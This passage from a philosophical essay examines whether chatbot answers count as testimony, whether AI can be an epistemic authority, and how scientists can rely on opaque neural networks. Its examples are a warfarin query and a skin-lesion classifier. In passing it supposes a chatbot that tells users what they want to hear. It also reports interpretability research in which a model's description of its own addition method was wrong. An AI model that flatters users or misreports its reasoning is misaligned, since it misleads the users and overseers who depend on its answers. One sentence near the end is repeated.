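Wheeler has found a real tension, but the example of the teacher doesn't fully support his conclusion. She chose to follow textbooks whose authors had the evidence, and her school could discipline her for departing from them. Her case shows that a speaker can testify without believing what they say, but not that there can be testimony for which no one is accountable.

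### Whether a machine has to be able to lie

Christopher Green argues more directly that "machine testimony really is testimony". Suppose two beliefs have the same content, are equally well supported, come from the same mental ability and feel the same to the person who holds them. Green thinks that either both are based on testimony or neither is. A patient who reads the warfarin sentence in a pharmacist's email and then on a chatbot's screen could well have two such beliefs. An assurance theorist would reject this test because it doesn't depend on whether anyone gave the patient an assurance.

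Other writers focus on lying. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a machine that prints out its internal state can break down but cannot be insincere, and that real assertion involves deciding whether to say what one believes. Wheeler and Philip Nickel agree that a testifier must be capable of insincerity but think that some machines are. Freiman and Miller give the example of a call centre that uses a recorded message to tell callers they are third in line. The number may be false, because the designers chose it to keep callers from hanging up. On Nickel's account the message is insincere, since the designers knew that people expect such messages to be true and deliberately made this one false. But it seems more natural to say that it is the designers who are lying.

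Freiman and Miller think that requiring the capacity for insincerity excludes too much. An airport employee who announces a gate change over a loudspeaker makes an assertion. A computer can make the same announcement, and passengers learn the same thing from it in the same way, although the computer can't lie. Freiman and Miller call such outputs "quasi-testimony". A machine's linguistic output is quasi-testimony if its designers intended it to resemble testimony closely enough in the user's experience, and it conforms to a norm that derives from, or resembles, the norm for human testimony in the same setting. The date printed on a photograph qualifies, but an MRI image does not because it is not linguistic.

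The chatbot's answer about warfarin clearly resembles testimony. Whether it meets the second condition depends on whether the makers built the chatbot to give accurate information about drugs or only to produce plausible text.

Freiman and Miller say "quasi" because they see four differences between machines and people, some of which have shrunk as AI has improved. They wrote in 2020 that machines could not make playful assertions and were largely confined to scripted situations, and that philosophers would need to rethink the idea if machines developed such abilities. Current chatbots make jokes and move between subjects without a script. The third difference is that machines make errors no person would make, such as charging a driver $81 billion for a tank of petrol. Chatbots still make strange errors, though many of their false answers look like ones a person might give. The fourth difference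 is that human testifiers have moral worth and machines do not, which doesn't depend on how well a machine uses language.

Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, defends AI testimony with an argument from deception and considers the notion of quasi-testimony unnecessary. That conclusion is attractive if the capacity to deceive is enough for testimony. But if a chatbot deceives only in the sense that the call-centre message does, the people who designed the chatbot are again the ones deceiving.

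### A third class of belief

Freiman later proposed a separate category, technology-based belief, for what people learn from machines that use natural language. Such machines are nonhuman sources, like instruments, but their content comes in sentences, as testimony does. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (2024), he develops the related notion of AI-testimony. An output counts as AI-testimony if it states or implies a proposition, no human is directly involved in producing it, and people experience it much as they experience human testimony.

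This describes the warfarin case well, but it gives the patient no guidance on when to believe the answer. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, raises this objection to Freiman's account of technology-based belief, which does not state when such beliefs are justified or count as knowledge. The definition of AI-testimony may also be too narrow. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, imagines a student who generates several essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union and submits one of them. The professor realises that an AI system wrote it but still learns something about the Soviet media from it. Because the student selected the essay, it may not count as AI-testimony under Freiman's definition.

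Iizuka thinks that neither existing category fits chatbots as it stands. Theories of instruments were not made for outputs that state propositions. Theories of testimony assume that the hearer comes to believe what the speaker said, but people who use chatbots often come to believe something other than what the output states. When Iizuka had ChatGPT translate philosophy into Japanese, it often translated the epistemological term "defeat" as the word for losing a battle or a lawsuit. Anyone who has noticed this pattern can put in the right word and so learn from the output without accepting it, as a person learns the time from a clock they have set ten minutes fast.

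Iizuka therefore classifies beliefs by how the recipient treats the source. Recipients treat a source as a testifier when they take its output at face value, and as an instrument when they interpret or correct it. A source treated as an instrument must be stable, meaning that its outputs vary with the facts in a regular way, but it does not have to be accurate. A clock that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast is useless. Treating people as instruments is often rude, but nobody minds if a user asks a chatbot the same question twenty times to learn its quirks, and millions of users can share what they find.

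For answers taken at face value, Iizuka considers whether users can filter out the false ones. Let *a* be the probability that an answer is true, and *b* the probability that the user correctly tells whether it is true or false. The user believes the answers that seem true and ignores the rest. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an answer the user believes is true is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

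Suppose 60 of a chatbot's 100 answers are true, and a user correctly judges 90% of the true answers and 90% of the false ones. The user will believe 54 true answers and 4 false ones, so about 93% of the answers the user believes are true, compared with 60% of all the chatbot's answers.

The patient with the warfarin prescription is unlikely to do so well. A patient who knows no pharmacology might judge no better than chance, which makes *b* 50%, and the formula gives 60%, the same as the chatbot's own reliability. Filtering mainly helps users who already know a lot about the subject. Iizuka accepts that how well people filter AI answers is an empirical question. Chatbots may not show the signs that reveal unreliable human speakers, and users who unconsciously treat a chatbot as a person may look for the wrong signs.

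### Modelling AI as a testifier

Cummins (2026), in *Can Machines Testify?*, argues that building human or biological requirements into the definition of testimony reflects intuitive bias rather than anything testimony requires. This is a good objection to definitions that exclude machines just because they are not alive. It is less clear that the objection affects the assurance view, which requires a speaker who can take responsibility. The ability to take responsibility is not a biological property, and a company can have it.

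Bell thinks that new definitions do little to answer the questions people have about AI. He assumes that current AI systems have no mental states and so do not literally testify, but he proposes to treat them as if they did when that helps to answer a question. Chemists similarly learn about molecules from ball-and-stick models without taking the models literally.

Bell takes his conditions for a good model from the philosopher Mary Hesse, with small changes. The human testifier and the AI system must share observable properties, and in the human case those properties must cause or ground the feature of interest. There must also be no known difference that would break this connection in the AI system. Suppose a patient wants to know which of two disagreeing chatbots to rely on. With two pharmacists, the patient would look at their past accuracy and any interest they had in selling the drug.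 Chatbots also have records of accuracy, and their makers may have interests. He thinks the chatbots' lack of beliefs does not matter here, because the question is which source is more likely to be right.

This is probably the most useful version of the view, because it doesn't require deciding first what a chatbot is. Its limits follow from Hesse's last condition. Bell notes, among other differences, that AI systems do not assert things sincerely, are not vulnerable to the consequences of their mistakes, and are not fit objects of resentment. A patient can usually set these differences aside when judging how likely the warfarin answer is to be true, but they matter a great deal to the questions of who has given the patient an assurance and whom the patient may blame.

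### Beliefs, commitments and blame

Critics of AI testimony object that no mind produced the words. The online essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) argues that readers care mainly about the thinking that produced a text, and that text from language models has no such thinking behind it. This objection is convincing for a letter of condolence but much less so for the warfarin answer, since the patient wants to know about the drugs and not about anyone's thoughts.

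Defenders can also point out that groups seem to testify to things none of their members believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case based on a 2002 report by the United Nations Population Commission. Suppose the report states that the population has risen in North America, stayed the same in Central America and fallen in South America. Suppose also that different members worked out each part, and none believed the whole statement until they read the report. The Commission would still seem to have testified to it.

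How much this supports the case for AI testimony depends on how group testimony works. If a group's testimony is just the testimony of an individual, such as a spokesperson, the testifier is still a human being. If the group itself testifies, a testifier need not have a single mind that holds the belief, which is more promising for AI. But even then, members of the Commission had evidence for each part of the statement, and the Commission can defend or correct its report. Freiman considered whether a chatbot's answers might be the group testimony of the people who wrote its training text, but rejected the idea, partly because those people never intended to testify in this way.

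A second objection is that a chatbot does not commit itself to anything. The usual reply compares chatbots to automated announcements. Elizabeth Fricker calls these announcements "fake testimony", yet she accepts that passengers who discover that a computer is announcing the departure times still have as good a basis for believing them, because in her view it matters that the announcement relays something known. The airport can also answer for the announcement, because its staff set the timetable and connected it to the loudspeaker. But the chatbot's answer about warfarin may not relay what anyone at the company knows, and nobody there decided it should give that answer.

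Freiman and Miller report that Goldberg makes a similar point about thermometers. The manufacturer may vouch for a thermometer's general reliability, but not for the reading of 38.2 degrees that a father gets when he takes his daughter's temperature. Freiman and Miller reply that human speakers do not always vouch for what they pass on. In their example, a policeman who wants to know how his wife is asks a paperboy, who asks a woman, who shouts to a neighbour, who shouts to the wife. The answer "she's fine" comes back the same way. If the policeman objects that his wife was ill that morning, the paperboy can fairly say that he is only passing on what he heard.

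The example shows that a messenger need not vouch for a message, but the message comes from the wife, who does. A chatbot that accurately quotes an entry from a named drug reference is rather like the paperboy. If it instead generates the sentence from its weights, it may not be passing on anyone's claim that these two drugs interact.

The third objection is that nobody can blame a chatbot. Goldberg's contrast between speakers and clocks depends on the same point, since a clock cannot be careless. Wheeler replies with the case of Jim, who steals a diamond, and Jill, who buys it and asks no questions. Jim is guilty of theft and Jill of trading in stolen goods, so each breaks a different rule. Wheeler thinks that testimony also has separate rules, for speakers making assertions and for hearers forming beliefs, so a hearer could be justified in believing a source to which the speaker's rules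 do not apply.

Wheeler's case supports the claim that a patient can learn from a source nobody can blame. But this doesn't make the source a testifier, since people also learn from thermometers. Testimony in the full sense needs someone who can answer for it, and Sparrow and Flenady (2025) report in *The Testimony Gap* that most critics hold that responsibility for what machines do always rests with human beings. Freiman and Miller's quasi-testimony is therefore testimony only in a weaker sense. They also write of "quasi-trust", which involves expecting a machine to meet certain norms as well as predicting that it will be right.

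### When the patient may believe the answer

Whether AI output counts as testimony could matter a lot to a non-reductionist, because the default right to believe what one is told covers testimony but not an instrument's output. In practice the difference is smaller, because anyone who knows that chatbots sometimes invent facts already has a reason to doubt them. Some non-reductionists also require hearers to watch for signs of error, and a patient who knows no pharmacology may not be able to spot them in a chatbot's fluent answer.

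A reductionist requires positive reasons for believing either a pharmacist or a chatbot, but the reasons are of different kinds. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, describes Fricker's version of reductionism, in which the hearer looks for the best explanation of why the speaker said something. If the best explanation is that the pharmacist is sincere and knows about drugs, the patient may believe the pharmacist. Sincerity plays no part in explaining a chatbot's answer, so the patient needs evidence that chatbots of this kind get drug interactions right.

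DuVall concludes that a belief based merely on a language model's testimony is not justified on the reductionist, non-reductionist or mixed accounts, although a language model can count as a credible expert under the right conditions. So a hearer who accepts that a chatbot testifies still needs evidence about the chatbot to have a right to believe it, much as they would on the instrument view.

On the assurance view, relying on a pharmacist differs from relying on a chatbot in a way that better evidence would not change. If the pharmacist is wrong, the patient can complain about the assurance the pharmacist gave, and if a doctor questions the answer, the patient can send the doctor to the pharmacist for the reasons. A patient who used the chatbot may have a complaint about how the company built or advertised it, but not about an assurance that someone gave.

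What the patient should do also depends on which answer the chatbot gives. "The drug interacts with warfarin" is a good enough reason to ring the pharmacist even if the chatbot is often wrong, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary phone call. "The drug does not interact with warfarin" needs much better support before the patient relies on it, because they could bleed dangerously if it is false.

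## The view that AI can be an authority without being a person

Some philosophers think that a program can be an epistemic authority without being a person. An epistemic authority is a source so much better placed on a question than the person relying on it that its verdict gives that person a special reason to believe. Suppose a doctor photographs a dark patch on a patient's skin, and a program classifies it as malignant when the doctor would have said it was benign. On this view, the program may be an authority for the doctor even though nobody has given the doctor an assurance or can blame the program if it is wrong.

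### Being better placed

*False Authorities* (Jäger 2024) defines a recognised epistemic authority as a source that someone correctly believes can help them reach their epistemic goals, because it is in a significantly better position than they are on the subject. The goals might be true beliefs, knowledge or understanding. Authority is relative to a person, a subject and a time, so a parent with an ordinary education can be an authority on algebra for a young child without being an expert.

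The word "correctly" in Jäger's definition excludes people who are wrongly treated as authorities. In 2021 an Austrian politician recommended products containing ivermectin, a drug mainly used to deworm livestock, against Covid-19. Pharmacies sold out of them, and the media reported serious poisonings. The people who followed his advice treated him as an authority, but on Jäger's definition he never was one. An authority's advantage must also be large enough. Someone who is right 90% of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 87% of the time, though a small gap may be enough when the stakes are high.

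Jäger adds that a source must reliably use its abilities to help. Larry Nassar, the American gymnastics team doctor who abused hundreds of girls and young women, knew far more medicine than his patients but systematically deceived them. Jäger therefore denies that he was a genuine authority. A chatbot that could give the right answer but usually gives whatever the user seems to want would presumably fail the same condition.

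Jäger thinks "source" is broad enough to cover AI systems, but he leaves open whether any authority they have depends on the authority of people. In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) was more inclined to think that it does. He observes there that people also speak of theories and instruments as having authority, but these are products of human inquiry, so the authority of persons is arguably more fundamental. One definition in that chapter requires an authority to be "able, and prepared" to help, and it is not obvious what it would mean for a program to be prepared.

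Rico Hauswald defended artificial epistemic authorities in 2025. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), he argues that AI can be an authority in a functional sense, because the differences in knowledge, the opacity and the deference resemble those we find with human authorities. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, gives similar reasons. Some medical systems make fewer errors than people do and detect patterns that no person could. Their users can't follow how they reach their results, much as patients often can't follow a doctor's reasoning. This last resemblance doesn't count in a system's favour, though, since a fraud's reasoning can be just as hard to follow.

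Some definitions of authority require an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons. Lange rejects these definitions because AI systems already seem to serve as authorities. But someone who accepts the definitions can conclude instead that the systems only seem to be authorities. A better objection is that the doctor wants to know about the patch, just as the patient on warfarin wanted to know about the drugs, and reliable verdicts are enough for that.

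The objection that AI lacks accountability is harder to dismiss. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies to Hauswald that language models cannot be authorities if they cannot take responsibility or be accountable. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) makes a related argument about science. Depending on a human expert is acceptable because somebody in the community understands the matter, and others can question that person and hold them to account. Current AI systems have no reputation at stake when they make claims, and a scientific community cannot discipline them as it does its members.

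A defender of the functional view can answer that accountability is evidence of reliability, and that good test results can take the place of that evidence. That may be enough for the doctor's belief about one patch, but it is less convincing for a whole field, because questioning experts is also how a community discovers mistakes that no test was designed to find.

### A pattern for accepting opaque AI

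In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) uses Hardwig's account of laypeople and experts as a "blueprint" for deciding when to accept AI that nobody can explain. Philosophers had been debating whether demands for transparency held AI to a higher standard than ordinary human reasoners. Ross thinks specialists are a better comparison. We expect ordinary people to explain an important decision in terms that most others can follow, but we don't expect this of a structural engineer, whose reasoning would make full sense only to someone with similar training.

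On this account, people value transparency mainly as a sign that a process is trustworthy, and there can be other signs. Patients trust doctors because institutions train and license them and can take the licence away. Standards bodies such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers have started comparable work on AI. Ross also adapts Hardwig's conditions for deferring to an expert. Where a decision could seriously affect people's welfare, they permit opaque AI only if:

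- neither people nor transparent programs have done the task on the intended scale;
- no transparent program could practically do it;
- nobody could explain the opaque system well enough in the time available.

Even then, the benefits of success must outweigh both the harm of failure and the harm of leaving the task undone. Under these conditions, a bank that could assess loans just as well with a formula everyone can read should not use an opaque network. Ross expects the conditions to rule out many existing uses. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Ross cites, wrote in 2019 that she had not yet come across a high-stakes decision that required a complete black box.

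But Hardwig asks when a layperson may believe an expert, while Ross's three conditions concern when people need an opaque system. A system could meet all three and still be wrong most of the time, so the reason to believe its output has to come from certification. The comparison with experts is weakest there. A doctor's reasoning is opaque to patients, but the examiners who certify doctors can follow it. Nobody can follow a large network's calculation in that way, so its certifiers have to judge it largely by its results.

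Ross recognises that the institutions that certify experts earned their standing over a long history, which AI lacks. Ross suggests measuring an AI system's history in epochs instead of years. But an epoch is one pass through the training data, so a thousand epochs can mean a thousand passes over the same examples, which is closer to practice than to a record on new cases. Ross also suggests checking whether independently built systems reach the same answer, which is more promising if the systems really are independent.

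### Preemption

If the skin program has passed every reasonable test and is an authority for the doctor, the doctor still has to decide what to do with their own opinion that the patch is benign. For human authorities, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's answer is preemption, the rule that an authority's verdict replaces one's own reasons and is not weighed against them. She adapted it from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. A driver who accepts the law's authority may know they are in a hurry, but they stop at a red light without weighing the hurry against the law.

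The main argument for preemption concerns track records. Raz imagines someone who knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes, but who still forms an independent opinion and then adds some weight to the authority's side. Whenever this person still contradicts the authority, they keep making mistakes at their own higher rate. Raz concludes that they can match the authority's record only by following the authority every time.

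Lackey reports in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that Zagzebski also cites experiments on guessing which light will flash. If the light is green 75% of the time, rats always choose green, so they are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, and if they pick those occasions at random, they are right 62.5% of the time.

Now suppose the skin program is right 95% of the time and the doctor 70%, that their errors are independent, and that the only possible answers are "malignant" and "benign". Over 1,000 patches, we should expect this:

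| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program right | 665 | 285 | 950 |
| Program wrong | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The doctor and the program disagree about 320 patches, and the program is right about 285 of them, or 89%. A doctor who always follows the program gets 950 patches right. If the doctor overrides it in a tenth of the disagreements, without being able to tell which of its answers are mistakes, the expected total falls to 925.

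Lackey replies that even if one should always follow an authority, that doesn't mean one should do so preemptively. The doctor could weigh every reason and find that the program's verdict always outweighs the others. Weighing also gives the doctor more information in this example, because the program is right about 98% of the time when the two agree and 89% of the time when they disagree. A doctor who has set their own opinion aside can only estimate 95% in both cases, and the difference might affect whether to order another test. Jäger reports a more general argument along these lines by Katherine Dormandy, that an authority's verdict and an independent reason of one's own together support a belief better than the verdict alone.

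### When the user can recognise the exceptions

Suppose next that the program was trained on very few pictures of fingernails. It is right about 96% of patches elsewhere, which make up nine tenths of the total, but only 50% of patches under the nails. Its overall accuracy is then

0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 50% = 91.4%.

The doctor is still right 70% of the time on both kinds of patch. A doctor who decides the nail patches alone, and follows the program on the rest, achieves

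0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 70% = 93.4%.

The program is much more accurate than the doctor overall, but always following it is no longer the best policy. Lackey makes the same objection to Raz when she proposes policies such as following an authority except when its claims are highly doubtful.

The doctor has to be fairly good at recognising the exceptions. Taking over a nail patch raises the chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points, but taking over any other patch lowers it by 26. Overriding the program therefore helps only if the program is weak on more than about 57% of the patches the doctor takes over. Fingernails are easy to recognise, but many weaknesses of AI systems are much harder to see, and a doctor who overrides the program whenever they feel confident could easily do worse than one who never overrides it.

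A preemptionist can accept all this and say that the program was never an authority on fingernails. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment*, which assumes preemption, similarly treats the scope of authority as finer-grained than that of expertise. Zagzebski likewise says that if a physician tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, the patient can stop regarding the physician as an authority. Lackey objects that the advice seems outrageous only in light of the patient's other beliefs, so the patient must have weighed it against them after all.

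Thomas Grundmann defends preemption against this challenge in *Preemptive Authority*. He thinks laypeople can check an authority without using their own views on the subject. As Jäger summarises him, they can notice that other authorities disagree, that the authority has made a logical mistake, or that its claim has false implications for another discipline.

Separating reasons about the program from reasons about the patch makes the dispute easier to assess. The program has seen few fingernails, which is a reason to doubt the program, and preemptionists can consistently accept it. But suppose the patient hit this thumb with a hammer last week. The injury makes a bruise more likely, and the program had only the photograph. Under strict preemption, the doctor must ignore the injury because it is a reason about the patch, but ignoring it would be foolish.

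Jan Constantin and Grundmann argue, according to Jäger, that an authority has generally already considered a layperson's reasons. This is often a fair assumption about a dermatologist, who would have asked about injuries, but it is false of a program whose only input is a photograph.

 

That assumption is often fair for a dermatologist, who would have asked about injuries, but false for a program whose only input is a photograph.

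### Lange's case for weighing

Lange argues that the usual objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI system. Users who know that a system has an excellent record may wrongly assume that it has taken their reasons into account. Systems that select what people read can also influence the standards those people would use to judge the systems. And a doctor who replaces their own reasons with an AI system's unexplained verdict has no medical reasons left for the diagnosis, whereas they could partly reconstruct a colleague's reasons.

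Lange adds that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn a user. This is truer of image classifiers than of current chatbots, which often express doubt, though they may not do so more often when they are wrong.

He proposes that users treat an AI authority's output as a contributory reason, to be combined with their other evidence. They should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference if:

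- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees;
- they have independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The fingernails fall under the first condition and the hammer under the last. A doctor who merely thinks that a patch looks harmless meets none of the conditions and so defers, as Raz would advise. In practice, Lange's rule is therefore closer to preemption with exceptions than to weighing everything. That is probably an advantage, given how much accuracy a doctor can lose by acting on such impressions, but the rule doesn't specify how much weight to give the hammer once the doctor decides to consider it.

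Lange thinks his account would help doctors keep their skills, because they would have to stay alert for exceptions. It would also give a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on morality or law, since somebody has to notice when a case is beyond what the system can handle. Whether people do notice is an empirical question. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* cites an experiment in which users who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions.

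Lange thinks few current AI systems easily qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks on its reliability and some way for users to detect cases where it is unreliable. Narrow medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation come closest.

### The expert as adviser

Lackey rejects preemption for human experts too. She thinks people should always treat experts as advisers and weigh their testimony with all the other evidence. In a trial, both sides may call expert witnesses, and the jury evaluates what they say. The jury would have little to do if an expert's word were authoritative.

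An adviser also has to be able to answer questions. In one of Lackey's cases, an oncologist named Matilda tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She knows this only because a competent colleague, Nancy, told her, without giving details. Lackey accepts that Matilda may know the diagnosis but argues that she is in no position to state it flatly as an expert, because she couldn't answer questions about it. A doctor who repeats the skin program's verdict is in a similar position, except that Matilda can ask Nancy for the reasons.

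A program that outputs only "malignant" is therefore a poor adviser, however accurate it is. A chatbot seems better suited to the role because it can answer follow-up questions. Lackey suggests judging advisers partly by how clearly they explain things and how well they listen, since laypeople can assess these qualities even when they can't tell who is right. This is risky with chatbots, because developers can make a chatbot clearer and more patient without making it more accurate. Lackey also requires advisers to be reliable, but users would need separate evidence that a chatbot is.

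### Whether the comparison with experts holds

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that an AI system can be an expert. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the abilities and character of the knower, and argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. But when a person successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking, the two form a hybrid agent, which can be both an expert and an authority. Ferrario et al. think questions about trust and any duty to defer should concern this hybrid, not the AI system alone.

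The fingernail example shows why this is attractive. The doctor and the program together are right 93.4% of the time, more often than either alone, because the doctor knows where the program is weak. In the earlier example, though, the doctor does best by following the program every time. The pair is then no more accurate than the program, and the doctor still can't say why a particular patch is malignant. If expertise requires understanding, it is unclear how adding this doctor supplies it.

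In a 2026 paper, Eloïse Boisseau also opposes the comparison with experts. In the announcement of a talk at the Collège de France, Boisseau objects to presenting high-performing systems as able to "make decisions" or "issue diagnoses". One could develop the objection by arguing that a doctor who issues a diagnosis takes a position they may have to defend, whereas the skin program only produces a label, even when the label is correct.

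Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy between AI and human experts was meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that AI is an expert. They argue that Boisseau's objections to the analogy fail. They also suggest that AI is a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

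Jäger's distinction between authority and expertise supports the first part of this reply. He borrows the example of a grandmother who can be an authority for her grandson on how fish breathe without being an expert on fish. If a person can be an authority without expertise, showing that AI lacks expertise isn't enough to show that it lacks authority.

However, this reply brings the view close to the instrument view. A thermometer is much better placed than a nurse's hand to show whether a patient has a fever, so if being better placed is enough for authority, the thermometer is an authority too. The authority view adds an account of how far users should set aside their own judgement, which is rarely an issue with thermometers because few people have a rival opinion about the reading.

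## The view that AI fits neither model

If even a thermometer can count as an authority, it is hard to say how relying on an instrument differs from believing an expert. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes the two and argues that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, fits neither. He accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on these networks, but denies that the justification comes from a record of past accuracy or from the grounds we have for relying on instruments or believing experts. Inkeri Koskinen, who asks how opaque AI affects trust among scientists, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion.

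Duede's problem arises only for some uses of AI. Astronomers who use a network to sort galaxies could do the same work themselves, only more slowly. Its opacity hardly matters because they can check its results. Opacity becomes a problem when scientists treat an output as a claim about the world and have nothing else to support it.

### Models that test equally well

Suppose a chemist trains two networks on a laboratory's archive to predict which compounds dissolve in water. Each correctly classifies 94% of the compounds kept out of training. One network responds to the chemical groups that make a compound soluble. The other responds mostly to size, because the soluble molecules in this archive happen to be small. Despite its equal test score, the network that relies on size will fail on a new family of large, soluble molecules. Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification,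 and Duede cites work from 2020 by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues showing that it makes models perform poorly in practice.

Duede adds that much real-world data is "fat-tailed", meaning that extreme cases turn up far more often than a bell curve would predict. A test can therefore include many odd cases and still miss most of those that turn up later. If the networks were transparent, the chemist could see which one relied on size and discard it. But they are opaque, so the chemist usually can't tell under what conditions either will fail. Duede concludes that a good record alone does not justify believing that a network is reliable.

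The point about rare cases is weaker than it looks. If each prediction counts as either right or wrong, a random sample of 1,000 cases will normally give the error rate to within about 3 percentage points, however strange the rare cases are. That estimate applies to later cases as long as they come from the same source. Rare cases cause trouble when the source changes, or when one mistake does far more harm than the others. A chemist who keeps to compounds like those in the archive therefore has good inductive grounds for relying on either network. Duede's argument is convincing for a chemist who wants predictions about new kinds of compound, as scientists often do.

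### Geiger counters and simulations

Some instruments are reliable because of a physical process. A Geiger counter, for example, contains a tube of inert gas with an electric field across it. When radiation ionises a gas particle, the particle releases an electron, which frees others, and this avalanche produces a charge the device can detect. If the voltage is high enough, this is physically necessary.

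The user of an instrument doesn't have to understand its physics. Astronomers in the seventeenth century did not know how their lenses magnified, and alchemists tested for acids with litmus centuries before chemists defined pH. They needed only good reason to believe that a continuous physical process connected the instrument to what they were observing, and they could find out by trial where the instrument stopped working.

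Duede thinks a neural network is different because the physics of the computer it runs on does not explain why its answers are right. Given enough time, someone could do the same calculation with pen and paper. The trained network is a mathematical function, and no law of nature links its output to the world the way the avalanche links the charge to the radiation.

A network that classifies X-rays does have a physical link to the patient, because radiation passes through the patient's body and produces the numbers that go into the network. But physics explains only how those numbers are produced. The step from the numbers to the word "tumour" depends on what the network has learned, and users are worried about that step.

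Other instruments are reliable because they carry out a procedure that people understand. To simulate a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), programmers use a method that approximates the motion in small steps. Nobody can follow every step of a long simulation, but mathematicians know why the method works and for which equations. Duede therefore thinks the kind of opacity Humphreys described does little harm in simulations. Scientists know all the arithmetic in a trained network but not what principles, if any, it implements, so they can't say when those principles apply.

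### Whether interpretability research changes this

Researchers could look for the principles through interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a network, but Duede objected in 2022 that its methods explained only how a model responds to particular inputs. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the pixels that most affected a classification but does not give a general rule. Researchers had also found in 2018 that some saliency methods produced much the same map even after the network's weights were scrambled. Duede also thought nobody had given a good reason to believe that networks contain general rules people could understand.

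Later work makes that last claim harder to defend. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its language models adds two-digit numbers. They found that one pathway estimates the sum, another works out its last digit, and the model combines the two. They tested accounts of this kind by suppressing parts of the model's internal activity and checking whether the output changed as they expected. When they asked the model how it had done the addition, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A network can therefore contain a procedure that people understand, even if its own explanation is wrong.

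This still falls well short of what Duede requires. Each trace shows how the model handled one prompt, and the researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding how a model adds 36 and 59 doesn't reveal when its predictions about a drug's side effects will fail. So the research weakens Duede's reason for doubting that networks contain intelligible rules, but scientists still cannot state the principles and limits of a large network as they can for a simulation.

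Kieval and Westerblad, in *Deep Learning as Method-Learning*, look for principles in how scientists build a network. Their example is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure. Suppose a positively charged amino acid sits next to a negatively charged one in the folded protein, and their attraction helps hold the structure together. If a mutation makes the first one negative, selection favors a mutation that makes the second positive. So two positions that tend to change together across related proteins are probably close together in the folded structure, even if they are far apart on the chain.

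AlphaFold2's designers knew this and chose a type of network good at relating distant parts of a sequence. They also built in a bias towards distances that obey the triangle inequality, the rule that no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two combined. Distances that break this rule cannot occur in a real three-dimensional structure.

Kieval and Westerblad call this kind of know-how pragmatic understanding, and argue that it gives scientists principled reasons to rely on a model they can't explain. This seems to me a better reply to Duede than tracing single outputs. It provides a reason, beyond past success, to expect success on new proteins, without requiring anyone to work out the rules from the weights. But it is only a partial reason, because a predicted structure can obey the geometry perfectly and still be wrong.

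### Experts and their reasons

Duede then asks whether scientists could rely on a network as they rely on each other. Suppose a physicist believes a theorem because a mathematician says it is true. The physicist can't follow the proof but knows that the mathematician is well regarded and that the proof has passed peer review. Duede argues that these are good reasons to believe the theorem only because there is a proof that somebody can evaluate. He quotes Hardwig's point that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence.

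Duede thinks it is harder than it seems to show that neural networks lack reasons. He supposes that they have reasons and argues that this would not help, because nobody could evaluate them. Saliency maps do not solve the problem, because they estimate how the output would change if the input were different, and researchers then have to infer what the network was responding to. The physicist, by contrast, doesn't have to work out the mathematician's reasons by guessing how the mathematician would answer other questions.

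This argument works best for a network that outputs only a label or a number. A current chatbot can write out a proof, and if a mathematician checks the proof, its source no longer matters. Duede's problem still applies when the stated reasons are too long or too difficult for anyone to check, or when they do not support the answer.

Duede proposes a new kind of justification to replace the familiar grounds. Scientists would observe and experiment on a network, much as they do with nature, and use what they found to decide when to rely on it. He considers interpretability techniques an early form of this, admits that they are not yet robust, and leaves most of the details to future work.

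Duede's proposal is sensible, but it may be less new than he claims, since people also established the limits of early telescopes by experiment. He answers that those experiments were on physical processes and a network is a mathematical function, though it is not obvious why this should make experiments on a network a different kind of evidence. He also considers the familiar grounds one at a time, but good test results, sound design and a partial account of the mechanism might be enough together even if none is enough alone. *Beyond transparency* (2025), a statement of computational reliabilism, combines evidence in roughly this way.

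### Someone who can answer for the instrument

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, begins by accepting what she calls the necessary trust view, which developed from Hardwig's work. On this view, large-scale science is possible only because scientists trust each other in the demanding sense, and checks such as peer review cannot remove the need for that trust.

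Instruments fit this picture because, as Goldberg argued, there are people behind them. As Koskinen reconstructs the accepted view, a biologist may rely on an electron microscope without understanding it if someone else understands how it works, takes responsibility for it and can be trusted.

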